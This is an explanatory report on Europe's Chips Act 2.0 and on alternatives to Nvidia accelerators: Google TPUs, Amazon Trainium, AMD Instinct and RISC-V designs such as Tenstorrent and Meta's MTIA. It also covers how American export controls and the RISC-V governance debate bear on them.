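The first European Chips Act, from 2023, was meant to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors expects the share to reach only 11.7%. The Act has led to more than €52 billion in planned public and private investment. But the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) says the Act concentrated too much on building large factories and too little on chip design, packaging, materials and demand.

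The Commission proposed a replacement in June 2026. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) puts the proposal's investment goal at €120 billion by 2035, including a €30 billion AI foundry at 3 nm. The plant would combine chipmaking with advanced packaging, and pilot production might start between 2030 and 2033. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in 2022, so Europe would be eight to eleven years behind even if the project stayed on schedule. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) also describes a "grand challenge" to develop processors and accelerators designed, and where appropriate manufactured, in the EU.

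The proposal has no budget yet because its funding depends on talks about EU spending for 2028 to 2034. Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's microelectronics unit, told Science|Business that he expected negotiations on the law to take 12 to 18 months, and that money would be scarcer than under the first Act. Frank Bösenberg, who runs the Silicon Saxony industry group, called the proposal "more a wish list than a real industrial policy".

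Amandine Reix, a French industry official, wants evidence that Europe has enough demand for the foundry. A rough calculation supports her doubts. The four main American designers needed about 400,000 advanced wafers for their AI chips in 2025. If Europe accounts for 5% of demand, its share is

400,000 × 0.05 / 12 = about 1,700 wafers a month

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes an estimated 21,000. European AI would have to grow about twelvefold to fill a plant of that size, and the buyers would have to want chips from a new foundry instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia could place orders there, but it has no obvious reason to prefer a more expensive European plant with an older process. Phone and car companies might take some of the capacity. Without customers like these, the plant would need subsidies for as long as it ran.

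Design may be the better place to start, because a European accelerator that customers wanted would give a European foundry something to make. According to SiPearl's founder, Philippe Notton, companies that design chips but don't manufacture them earn about half of the world's chip revenue, and European firms have less than 1% of that market. Notton has an interest in more support for European chip design firms.

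### Samsung and Rapidus

Until then, European designers can look for a foundry outside Taiwan. Samsung is the more realistic choice. It already makes advanced chips for outside customers, and it can supply the processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging itself. Its main weakness is low yields at 2 nm. Weak demand for Samsung's factories could help a small European designer, because the designer's orders would matter more to Samsung than to TSMC.

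Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government money, made its first 2 nm test transistors at its factory in Hokkaido in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. It wants to fill small orders quickly for chip designers, which would suit European start-ups. But it has never manufactured a commercial chip, and meeting the 2027 date would be impressive for a company starting with one of the most advanced processes in the world.

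Relying on Samsung or Rapidus would not free Europe from American export controls. Both companies use American design software and machines, and Rapidus bases its process on technology from IBM, so the foreign direct product rule can apply to their chips. They need no licence to supply an ordinary European customer today. If BIS added EU members to its list of restricted destinations, however, they would need American permission to ship the most powerful chips to Europe. The South Korean and Japanese governments might protest, but the two companies would have the same reasons as TSMC to comply.

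A second foundry would help Europe more in a war or blockade around Taiwan. Samsung's Korean factories and Rapidus's plant in Hokkaido could still produce European designs after TSMC's Taiwanese factories had stopped. But designers would need to have adapted their chips to Samsung's or Rapidus's process before the crisis, because that work can take a year or more.

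## Google, Amazon and AMD chips as alternatives to Nvidia

A company trying to replace Nvidia has to find a foundry and design an accelerator that works in clusters of thousands, for months at a time, with software that developers are willing to use. Google, Amazon and AMD have each tried to build such a chip, with far more money than Europe's start-ups and better access to factories than Huawei. The time they took is the best available evidence of how long a newcomer needs.

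### From first chip to first leading model

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, but that chip could only run models that were already trained. The second version, announced in May 2017, could also train them. In October 2018 Google released BERT, then the best model for many language tasks. It had trained the larger version for four days on 64 TPU chips. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, one of the most capable language models of its time, on 6,144 fourth-generation chips, reaching 46% of their peak speed. It has since trained its Gemini models on TPUs.

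Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and released its first AI accelerator, Inferentia, in late 2019. It could run models but not train them. Customers could rent Trainium, Amazon's first training chip, from October 2022. Amazon trained its Nova models, released in December 2024, partly on Trainium and partly on Nvidia chips, but they didn't lead the field. The first leading models trained on Trainium came from Anthropic, which by October 2025 had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips at one site for training and running Claude. Neither company has said which version of Claude was the first to rely mainly on Trainium, so the date of that change is approximate.

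AMD shipped its first Instinct accelerators in 2017. They have powered some of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2022, including Frontier in Tennessee. In 2023 researchers there trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 accelerators at 32% of peak speed, but only for long enough to measure performance. In November 2025 the start-up Zyphra released a small language model that it had trained entirely on AMD chips, but no developer appears to have trained a leading model on them.

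| Company | First AI accelerator | First chip for training | First leading model | Years from first accelerator | Years from first training chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2015 | 2017 | BERT, 2018, or PaLM, 2022 | 3 or 7 | 1 or 5 |
| Amazon | 2019 | 2022 | Claude, by 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| AMD | 2017 | 2017 | None known | 9 so far | 9 so far |

Training BERT is a weak test by today's standards, because it used 64 chips, which don't need the networking and fault handling of a large cluster. Google and Amazon took six or seven years to reach training runs on thousands of chips.

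AMD's slower progress is probably due to its customers more than its hardware. Google and Amazon each had a leading AI developer willing to work with an unfinished product. Google's own researchers wrote software for the TPU, and Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose engineers helped improve Trainium's software. AMD mostly sold to companies that could buy Nvidia chips instead and had little reason to fix AMD's problems. This explanation rests on only three cases, but it suggests that a European chip would need a developer like Mistral to commit to it early.

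A newcomer outside the United States may need more than six years, because Google and Amazon could always order from TSMC and buy the best memory. Huawei has already had seven years since it released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Like Amazon, a newcomer can save some time by copying methods that Google had to invent.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Google's TPUs had a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 million to 4.5 million) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about a fifth of the world total. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI counts 1.5 of these as one H100, so they equal about 930,000 H100s.

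AMD's share is harder to estimate. AMD sold over $5 billion worth of Instinct chips in 2024. Assuming a price of $15,000 per chip, and given that each has 1.3 times the H100's rated speed, those sales would be equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. If AMD sold slightly more in 2025, the total for the two years would be equivalent to about a million H100s. Most AMD chips have gone to Meta and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI.

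| Designer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (the remainder) | 13.4 million | 67% |
| Google | 4 million | 20% |
| AMD (rough estimate) | 1 million | 5% |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 0.9 million | 5% |
| Huawei (ChinaTalk's estimate) | 0.7 million | 4% |

Google and Amazon have a strong financial reason to design their own chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch also estimates that Google pays Broadcom, which handles the TPU's production, about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU. That chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Google pays about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. An H100 has usually sold for more than $20,000. Neither estimate includes networking or the full cost of designing the chip, but the saving is still large.

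Most of that saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, by Epoch AI's estimate, and sells for $30,000 or more. A country that can't buy from TSMC would save much less by designing its own chip, because its manufacturing costs would be higher.

### Links between thousands of chips

Developers often split a training run among groups of chips, which process different pieces of text and then average the resulting corrections to the model. If the chips pass their data around a ring, each chip has to send about twice as much data as its own corrections contain.

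Suppose each chip holds 10 gigabytes of corrections, must send 20 gigabytes to share them, and takes a second to do the arithmetic for one step. Over links that carry 1,000 gigabytes per second, sending the data takes 0.02 seconds, and the chips spend 98% of their time calculating. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 0.4 seconds, and the time spent calculating falls to 71%. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending some data while the chips are still calculating, but slow links always add some delay.

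Google connects each training TPU directly to six neighbours in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so a message crosses at most half of the grid along each dimension. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives an example of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, where the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The torus suits averaging, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In mixture-of-experts models, a chip may have to send data to any other chip, so Google connects the TPU 8i, its version for running models, in a network whose longest route is seven hops.

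The training version, the TPU 8t, comes in groups of up to 9,600 chips, and a second network called Virgo can connect more than 134,000. If a TPU 8t handles 16-bit numbers at a quarter of its 4-bit speed, as is usual, one full group running at 40% utilisation would take about 478 days to complete the example run of 5×10²⁶ operations. At the same utilisation, 134,000 chips would take 34 days. Google says its software can spread a training run over more than a million TPUs at several sites, but a completed run of that size would be better evidence.

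Amazon linked Trainium2 chips in groups of 64 and Trainium3 chips in groups of up to 144, and connected the groups with its own data-centre network. Its largest site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had an estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. If they could all train one model together, they would finish the example run in about 30 days.

AMD was slowest to develop systems that link many chips together. Until 2026 it generally linked only eight accelerators at full speed, although Nvidia had been selling racks of 72 since early 2025. AMD bought the server designer ZT Systems in 2025, partly for its engineers. Its new Helios rack connects 72 MI455X chips. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* describes a version with an Ethernet switch designed with Broadcom and 31 terabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.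 Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026) reports that AMD has also added the MI450X, which has less memory but keeps the rack's throughput. That could help AMD build more racks while memory is scarce.

### Software to replace CUDA

Google's XLA compiler let it write fewer kernels by hand than Nvidia did for CUDA. XLA takes a whole model, combines operations that can run together, and generates code for the TPU. Developers usually write the model in JAX, a Python library from Google. For the few operations where the compiler's code isn't fast enough, they can write their own kernels in Pallas.

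This worked well inside Google but put off outsiders, most of whom use PyTorch. Older tools for running PyTorch on TPUs often required changes to the code. In April 2026 Google released a preview of native PyTorch support, which Gupta and Mugazambi say can run existing models without changes. Meta, where PyTorch originated, now uses such software to run models on TPUs in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Training a large model at Meta would be a harder test than running one.

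Amazon also built its Neuron software on XLA and added a language for writing kernels. Anthropic's engineers write many of the low-level programs for Trainium themselves, so Amazon did not have to make the software easy for everyone before a leading developer could use it. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 now offers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 for running models in SemiAnalysis's tests.

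AMD instead made its software resemble CUDA. Its ROCm platform includes many functions with nearly the same names as Nvidia's, along with a tool that translates CUDA code. PyTorch has worked with ROCm since 2021. Programmers can also use Triton, a language from OpenAI, to write a kernel once and compile it for either Nvidia or AMD chips, though the kernel may still need tuning for each. But when SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI300X in December 2024, it found so many software bugs that its team needed help from AMD's engineers to train models properly.

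Even mature software like XLA can have subtle bugs. In 2025, one bug occasionally made TPUs discard the most likely next word, which was part of the reason some users got worse answers from Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so its engineers have to check that all of them give equally good results. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can take on this extra work more easily than a start-up or a university can.

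### Keeping a run going for months

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had about four hardware faults a day. At the same rate per chip, the 161,000 chips in the example run would have about 40 a day, or one every 36 minutes. If restarting and repeating lost work took ten minutes after each fault, the cluster would lose 28% of its time.

Google aims for the TPU 8t to spend over 97% of its time on useful work, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. With a fault every 36 minutes, that allows about one minute of lost time per fault. The system detects bad links and routes data around them without stopping the job. Optical switches, which redirect beams of light between fibres, can also rearrange the connections so that working chips replace a failed group.

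Google has achieved a figure like this before. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models gives 97% for the largest training job, up from 85% with earlier methods. Engineers kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, which are much faster to reload than copies on disk. They also had to look for chips that produced wrong results without reporting a fault, a problem they expected to affect training every week or two.

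Amazon and Anthropic haven't published a comparable figure for Trainium. Anthropic's growing use of the chips suggests that they are reliable enough for training, although Anthropic also uses them to run models. There is the least evidence for AMD's chips. Supercomputers such as Frontier show that tens of thousands of AMD accelerators can work together on scientific problems, but those jobs usually last hours or days, while a leading training run takes months.

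### Contracts and deliveries

Anthropic has made the largest known commitments to chips other than Nvidia's. Its securities filing of October 2026, as summarised in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026), lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion for Google's cloud. The filing doesn't give the TPU share of the cloud contract. Anthropic also expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. These sums total roughly $400 billion, about half of its planned spending on computing power.

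Most of that capacity has yet to be built. Amazon has delivered more so far. By the end of 2025, about a million of its Trainium2 chips were running at two sites built for Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). At that rate it would install 2.3 million a year, although some of them are Nvidia's. Amazon expects its next chip, Trainium4, to arrive in the second half of 2027 with ten times Trainium3's computing power, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

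OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD was in effect paying a leading developer to adopt its chips, because in return it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI meets certain targets.

AMD's first Helios racks had reached five large AI companies by early November, and the company expected deployments to grow considerably before the end of the year, according to 新浪网's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026). Meta was still testing early systems.

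The cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity, or 8% of the 6 gigawatts. The first part should open in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). At an assumed 3 kilowatts per accelerator, the contract covers about 150,000 chips, enough for large-scale training if OpenAI can use them together. A leading model trained on AMD chips could appear in 2027 or 2028, ten or eleven years after the first Instinct, though OpenAI might use the chips mainly to serve users.

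OpenAI, until now one of Nvidia's most important customers, plans to buy TPUs as well, and has advertised for an engineer to adapt its best models to them for training and inference. If OpenAI also trains on TPUs, this would be strong evidence that a leading developer can move away from CUDA after years of relying on it.

### Cerebras and chips for fast answers

The American company Cerebras makes a processor out of nearly a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. Its current chip covers 462 square centimetres, 57 times the area of an H100 die, and works around defects by switching off faulty cores. It has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, which the cores can read much faster than separate memory stacks.

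Cerebras's chips have trained complete models, but only small ones. In 2023, its partners in the United Arab Emirates used them to train Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, on 395 billion pieces of text. That took about 3.1×10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the example run. The company has found a market in inference, and its largest contract, worth over $10 billion, is for running OpenAI's models quickly. Seven years after its first chip, it has not shown that it can train a leading model.

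On-chip memory is fast but takes up a lot of silicon. At 16 bits per parameter, 44 gigabytes holds a model of only 22 billion parameters, so larger models must be spread over several wafers or fed in from outside. Training needs more space still, for corrections and intermediate results. Amazon has combined the two approaches in Trainium3SR, which speeds up answers but not training. A Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, and a chip with fast on-chip memory generates the answer. This raised the peak speed of Amazon's Ergo model from 400 to 2,200 pieces of text per second, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*.

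### Why these chips don't get around American controls

American export rules cover accelerators based on their speed and origin, regardless of brand. Google, Amazon, AMD and Cerebras are American companies, and TSMC makes most of their advanced chips, which fall under the foreign direct product rule. The table shows each chip's TPP, the rules' measure of speed, calculated from the company's published specifications. The last column shows how many of each chip it takes to reach 12 million TPP, the limit above which the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres with Chinese customers.

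| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 10,700 | 2.9 | 1,124 |
| Trainium3 | 20,100 | 4.9 | 596 |
| TPU 8t | 50,400 | 6.5 | 238 |
| MI455X | 160,000 | 19.6 | 75 |

All four are far above the 4,800 TPP at which a chip needs a licence for China. Without a licence, a data centre could offer Chinese customers little more than one Helios rack of 72 MI455X chips.

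Trainium3's TPP is just below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, and its memory bandwidth is also within the limit. Amazon could therefore apply to sell it to China once it is on general sale, though either the US or the Chinese government could still block the sale.

European buyers don't currently need a licence for any of these chips, but Amazon's Trainium can only be rented. AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to anyone who may legally buy them, and Finland has hosted a European supercomputer with about 12,000 of them since 2022. Google only rented out its TPUs until 2026, when it began selling them, though it keeps most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). The largest known buyers of TPUs are American. By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including those who rent (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i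 Max*). Trainium is still available only through Amazon's cloud, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, plans to offer it elsewhere at the end of 2027.

A European company that bought AMD chips instead of Nvidia's would depend less on Nvidia's prices and delivery times, but would be no better protected against an American cutoff.

The alternatives also add little to the world's supply of accelerators while components are short. They use the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips, so more TPUs can mean fewer Nvidia accelerators. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links TSMC's capacity even to Amazon's decision to sell its chips.

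## RISC-V processors for AI

Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips all fall under American export rules, and some governments hope that RISC-V offers a way to avoid them. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Most laptops and servers use x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD, and nearly all phones use an instruction set from the British company Arm. Designing a processor with either one requires the owner's permission, which governments can stop the owner from giving. In 2022 Arm decided not to offer Alibaba its best server cores because it expected the American and British governments to refuse permission, according to the Financial Times.

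RISC-V International, the association that maintains RISC-V, publishes the specifications under permanent open licences and charges no royalties, so no owner can withhold them. It publishes only specifications, so a company still has to design a processor or license a design, find a factory, buy memory and write software.

AI accelerators also need this freedom less than other chips do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that their designers typically use in-house instruction sets. Huawei developed its own for Ascend, so no supplier could have withheld one. Huawei does lack HBM and access to the best factories, but RISC-V can't provide either.

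### Hosts, control cores and accelerators

RISC-V can appear in three places in an AI server. The first is the host, a central processor like SiPearl's Rhea1 that sends work to the accelerators. In July 2025 Nvidia said at a conference in Shanghai that it was adapting CUDA to work with RISC-V hosts. AMD and the American designer SiFive are doing the same for AMD's software, according to Design & Reuse's *SiFive and AMD Collaborate to Optimize AMD ROCm on RISC-V Datacenter Servers*. In both cases the GPU still does the model's arithmetic, so a Chinese company that cannot buy the GPU gains nothing. CUDA on RISC-V might help Nvidia, because a customer could switch to a Chinese host and keep its Nvidia software.

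Suitable hosts are only starting to appear. SiFive's BigSky server has 32 cores (Lilly, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*, 2026). NextSilicon, an Israeli company, plans volume production of a RISC-V server processor in the first quarter of 2028 (ServerNews, *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС*, 2026). A common specification for RISC-V servers, which lets one operating system run on different companies' machines, came out in 2026 (TMTPost, *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*).

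RISC-V is already common in small control cores inside other chips that handle jobs such as security and power management. Nvidia began replacing its own microcontrollers with RISC-V cores in 2015 and expected to ship a billion of them in 2024, according to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The GPU's arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls "CUDA cores", use Nvidia's own instruction set, though CSIS at one point applies that name to the RISC-V cores. Containing RISC-V cores for years has not made Nvidia's GPUs any easier to replace.

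The third use is an accelerator built around RISC-V cores. This is the only one that could replace Nvidia's chips for training.

### Vector and matrix instructions

A basic RISC-V instruction works on one pair of numbers, which is far too slow for AI. The vector extension, which RISC-V International ratified in 2021, adds instructions that work on a whole row of numbers at once. Chip designers can choose the row's length. A program checks how many numbers the processor can handle at once, so the same code runs on small and large chips.

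Vectors alone are not enough for training. A core with 512-bit vectors handles 32 16-bit numbers at a time. If it completes one such multiply-and-add instruction per cycle at 2.5 gigahertz, its peak speed is

32 × 2 × 2.5 billion = 160 billion operations per second

and it would take about 6,200 of these cores to match one H100.

Matrix instructions do much better because they reuse their inputs. Multiplying two 32 × 32 blocks takes 32³ = 32,768 multiplications but uses only 2,048 input numbers, so each number is used 32 times. A matrix unit loads the blocks once and does all the arithmetic close to where it stores them. In Tenstorrent's Blackhole accelerator, one matrix instruction performs 2,048 multiplications and as many additions, while a vector instruction processes 32 values.

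RISC-V International had not ratified a matrix extension by the end of 2025, though several proposals were in progress. Companies that could not wait added their own matrix instructions, so code tuned for one company's chip may not run on another's. A spokesperson for the chip designer Ventana told CSIS that the aim was to take new instructions through the standards body to prevent fragmentation, but companies in a hurry could go ahead alone. RISC-V's main promise is software that everyone can share, but so far sharing is hardest for code that uses matrix instructions, which matter most in training.

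### Tenstorrent

Tenstorrent, led by the chip designer Jim Keller, makes the best-known RISC-V accelerators. Its current one, Blackhole, has 120 main cores. Each contains five small RISC-V processors, a matrix unit, a vector unit and 1.5 megabytes of memory, according to *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026), a paper on software for the chip. The matrix and vector units do the model's arithmetic, not the 600 small processors. In each core, two of the small processors move data in and out, and the other three load the arithmetic units, issue their instructions and store the results. The chip also has 16 larger RISC-V cores and is made at 6 nm, according to Tenstorrent slides hosted by EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre.

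Blackhole performs 745 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 372 trillion at 16 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The 16-bit figure is 38% of an H100's and may overstate the chip's speed in training. The chip's multipliers are narrow, so it processes 16-bit numbers in multiple passes. Two passes cover nearly all of the bits, and four cover all of them. The advertised speed is consistent with two passes, and using four would halve it.

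The chip's most unusual feature is its memory, 32 gigabytes of the GDDR6 found in graphics cards, with about 15% of the H100's bandwidth. The low bandwidth is a serious drawback when a model answers one user at a time, but it matters less in training, which uses each weight on thousands of pieces of text at once. Using GDDR6 lets Tenstorrent avoid HBM and the packaging that goes with it, both of which are scarce.

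Tenstorrent sells Galaxy servers with 32 Blackhole chips each. The host processor is an AMD EPYC, so even these servers depend on x86. Each server's list price is $160,000, according to Tenstorrent's *Run Anything, Fast*, up from $110,000 at the launch in April 2026.

Software is the main obstacle to wider use. Tenstorrent advertises that 90% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, "just work". Moritz and Dong had more trouble when they ran existing programs. Missing or incorrect operations were "pervasive" with Google's JAX, and Tenstorrent's PyTorch support could not run unmodified code. They fixed these problems with nearly 400 patches, which changed over 50,000 lines. Both accounts could be true, because running a popular finished model is easier than supporting everything a developer might write.

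The solution makes the chip look like a Google TPU to PyTorch and JAX, so most TPU software runs on the chip unless it contains custom kernels. A newcomer can therefore reuse some of the work Google has done over the past decade. The chip runs standard tools for training and fine-tuning, but most of the measurements come from a workstation with four chips.

Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion, after takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm (Dina, 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*). It plans to spend the money on deploying Galaxy servers that run open-weight models, and on the designs it licenses to companies such as Samsung and LG. The customers it has named, including the trading firm Virtu and the data-centre company Equinix, also want to run models rather than train large ones.

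### Meta's MTIA and the purchase of Rivos

Meta has taken RISC-V accelerators further than anyone else, though it makes them only for its own use. The first version of its MTIA chip, presented in 2023, had 64 processing elements, each with two RISC-V cores and dedicated matrix hardware. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) classifies the first version as a chip for running models and the second as one that can also train them. In practice, Meta used the second mainly to run the models that choose posts and advertisements.

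In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips and announced four new versions. The MTIA 300 was already in production for training recommendation models. Meta says the MTIA 400 performs 3,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, three times as many as an H100, and has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Meta had finished testing it in the laboratory. The later MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for running generative models.

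Meta agreed in autumn 2025 to buy Rivos, a Californian start-up that was designing a RISC-V server processor and a GPU-style accelerator. Rivos had not yet sold a chip, so Meta was buying its engineers and designs.

Meta still buys large numbers of accelerators from Nvidia and AMD and now also runs models on Google's TPUs, so it evidently does not yet consider MTIA a full replacement. Like any other American accelerator, MTIA depends on TSMC and imported HBM.

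### XuanTie and Esperanto

Alibaba's research arm designs the XuanTie family of RISC-V cores, which other companies can license. It introduced a server core, the C930, in February 2025 and a faster one, the C950, a year later. Alibaba reported a score of over 70 for the C950 on SPECint2006, a standard test of general computing. These cores have vector and matrix instructions and can run AI models, but they work best as host processors that manage separate AI accelerators.

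The Chinese company Sophgo built a 64-core server chip from earlier XuanTie cores. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, after TSMC-made dies were found in Huawei's accelerators, and the United States added the company to its Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo's case shows that an open instruction set gives a chip designer little protection, since the company could still use RISC-V but TSMC would no longer make its chips.

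Esperanto Technologies, a Californian start-up founded in 2014, came closest to doing all of a model's arithmetic on RISC-V cores. Its 7 nm chip had more than 1,000 small cores, each with its own vector and matrix hardware, and drew about 20 watts. Esperanto designed the chip for recommendation models and found few customers. The company began winding down in 2025 after larger firms hired away most of its engineers.

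| Product | What the RISC-V cores do | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | Control | 372 | Running language and video models |
| Meta MTIA 300 | Control and vector arithmetic | 600 | Training recommendation models at Meta |
| Meta MTIA 400 | Control and vector arithmetic | 3,000 | Laboratory tests complete by March 2026 |
| Alibaba XuanTie C950 | Host processor | – | Design for licensing |
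| Esperanto ET-SoC-1 | All arithmetic | – | Company closed |

### The largest models and clusters so far

Publicly documented training runs on RISC-V accelerators are tiny. The largest attempt at a language model appears to be *AGILLM-3-Large*, a proof of concept with 698 million parameters on two of Tenstorrent's older Wormhole chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 4,000 times as many parameters. Another project, *tt-tnt*, trained a 22-million-parameter model from scratch on a single Blackhole. Meta's recommendation models are probably much larger than the models from these two projects, but Meta has not published the sizes of those it trains on MTIA.

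The largest Tenstorrent system with published results had 16 Galaxy servers, or 512 chips. According to Wccftech, it ran DeepSeek-R1 at more than 350 tokens per second for each user. Tenstorrent's biggest customer installation belongs to the Japanese company ai&, in Tokyo (Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent’s Galaxy Blackhole*), but its size is not public. Tenstorrent offers configurations of 36 or more servers, which would contain at least 1,152 chips. Meta has far more MTIA chips in total, though it hasn't described a cluster that trains one large model on them.

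The formula for training scale shows how far this is from a leading run. For the example run on Blackholes at 40% utilisation, it gives

5×10²⁶ / (372×10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) = about 432,000 chips

| Chip | Chips needed at 40% utilisation | Chips needed at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | 432,000 | 691,000 |
| MTIA 300 | 268,000 | 429,000 |
| MTIA 400 | 54,000 | 86,000 |

The Blackholes would fill 13,500 Galaxy servers, which would cost about $2.2 billion at list price and draw 135 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. By comparison, 161,000 H100s at $20,000 each would cost $3.2 billion. A large developer could afford the servers, but it would be difficult to run 840 times as many chips together as in Tenstorrent's published test, with software that outsiders have only just made compatible with ordinary training code.

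Meta could plausibly build enough MTIA 400 chips for large-scale training. The first leading model trained on RISC-V accelerators may well come from an American company whose chips are made in Taiwan, which would not help developers in China or Europe.

American export controls apply to these chips as they do to others. The TPP of Tenstorrent's Blackhole is 372 × 16, or 5,952, so it needs a licence for China. Under the November rule, a data centre could use about 2,000 Blackholes, or 63 Galaxy servers, to serve large Chinese customers before needing a licence. American law can also restrict exports of Tenstorrent's core designs, which, unlike the RISC-V specifications, are not public.

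### Why RISC-V International moved to Switzerland

RISC-V began in 2010 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A US-based foundation took over the standard in 2015. In 2019 the foundation decided to move to Switzerland after several foreign members raised concerns about American trade restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. It incorporated there as a new association in March 2020.

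Accounts of why RISC-V International moved to Switzerland differ slightly, though both involve fear of what the US government might do. CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* links the move to the risk of breaching American sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. RISC-V International denies that any one country or company prompted it, and notes that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V. It says members wanted assurance that they would still have access decades later.

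Senator Tom Cotton objected that a technology developed with American public money was leaving the country (TechHQ's *US chip project moves to Switzerland, preempts ‘geopolitical disruption’*). The association says that most of the initial money came from Intel and Microsoft, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for some early processors and much of the later research. Washington also lost little in the move that it could have kept, because Berkeley had published the instruction set in 2011.

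### Proposals to restrict American contributions

In 2023, 18 members of Congress asked the administration how it would stop China from dominating RISC-V. They worried that Chinese companies would use it to design good processors without needing a licence that Washington could block. The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

In September 2025, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, made the proposal more specific in a letter. Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, which are on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board. Warner asked BIS to consider its "deemed export" powers, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export (Senator Warner's office (2025)). BIS could use these powers where American firms contribute to projects that listed Chinese companies help to govern.

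RISC-V is difficult to control because American export rules generally exempt published information. Warner acknowledges in his letter that BIS has not applied the rules to most open-source technology. BIS could restrict what American engineers share privately before a specification is published, but anyone could still read the published version. BIS cannot stop RISC-V International, a Swiss association, from publishing specifications, or stop its Chinese members from taking part. CSET concludes that the only clear option is to limit participation by American companies.

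Such a limit would probably hurt those companies more than Chinese ones. They would still want to use RISC-V but would lose their influence over it, and start-ups might move abroad. Restrictions on Huawei had a similar effect in 2019, when they drove American firms out of telecoms standards bodies and BIS had to write an exception to let them back in. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer whose products use RISC-V processors, wrote to the White House opposing any restrictions on sharing the technology (bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*).

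A better argument for restrictions is that if the thresholds for AI chips stay fixed, ordinary processors will eventually cross them, and an open instruction set would then help China make controlled chips. Ordinary processors are still some way off. Europe's 80-core Rhea1 has a TPP of about 205 without special matrix instructions, or 4% of the 4,800 threshold. For now, the restrictions would mostly affect processors that American rules already let China buy.

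### China's promotion of RISC-V

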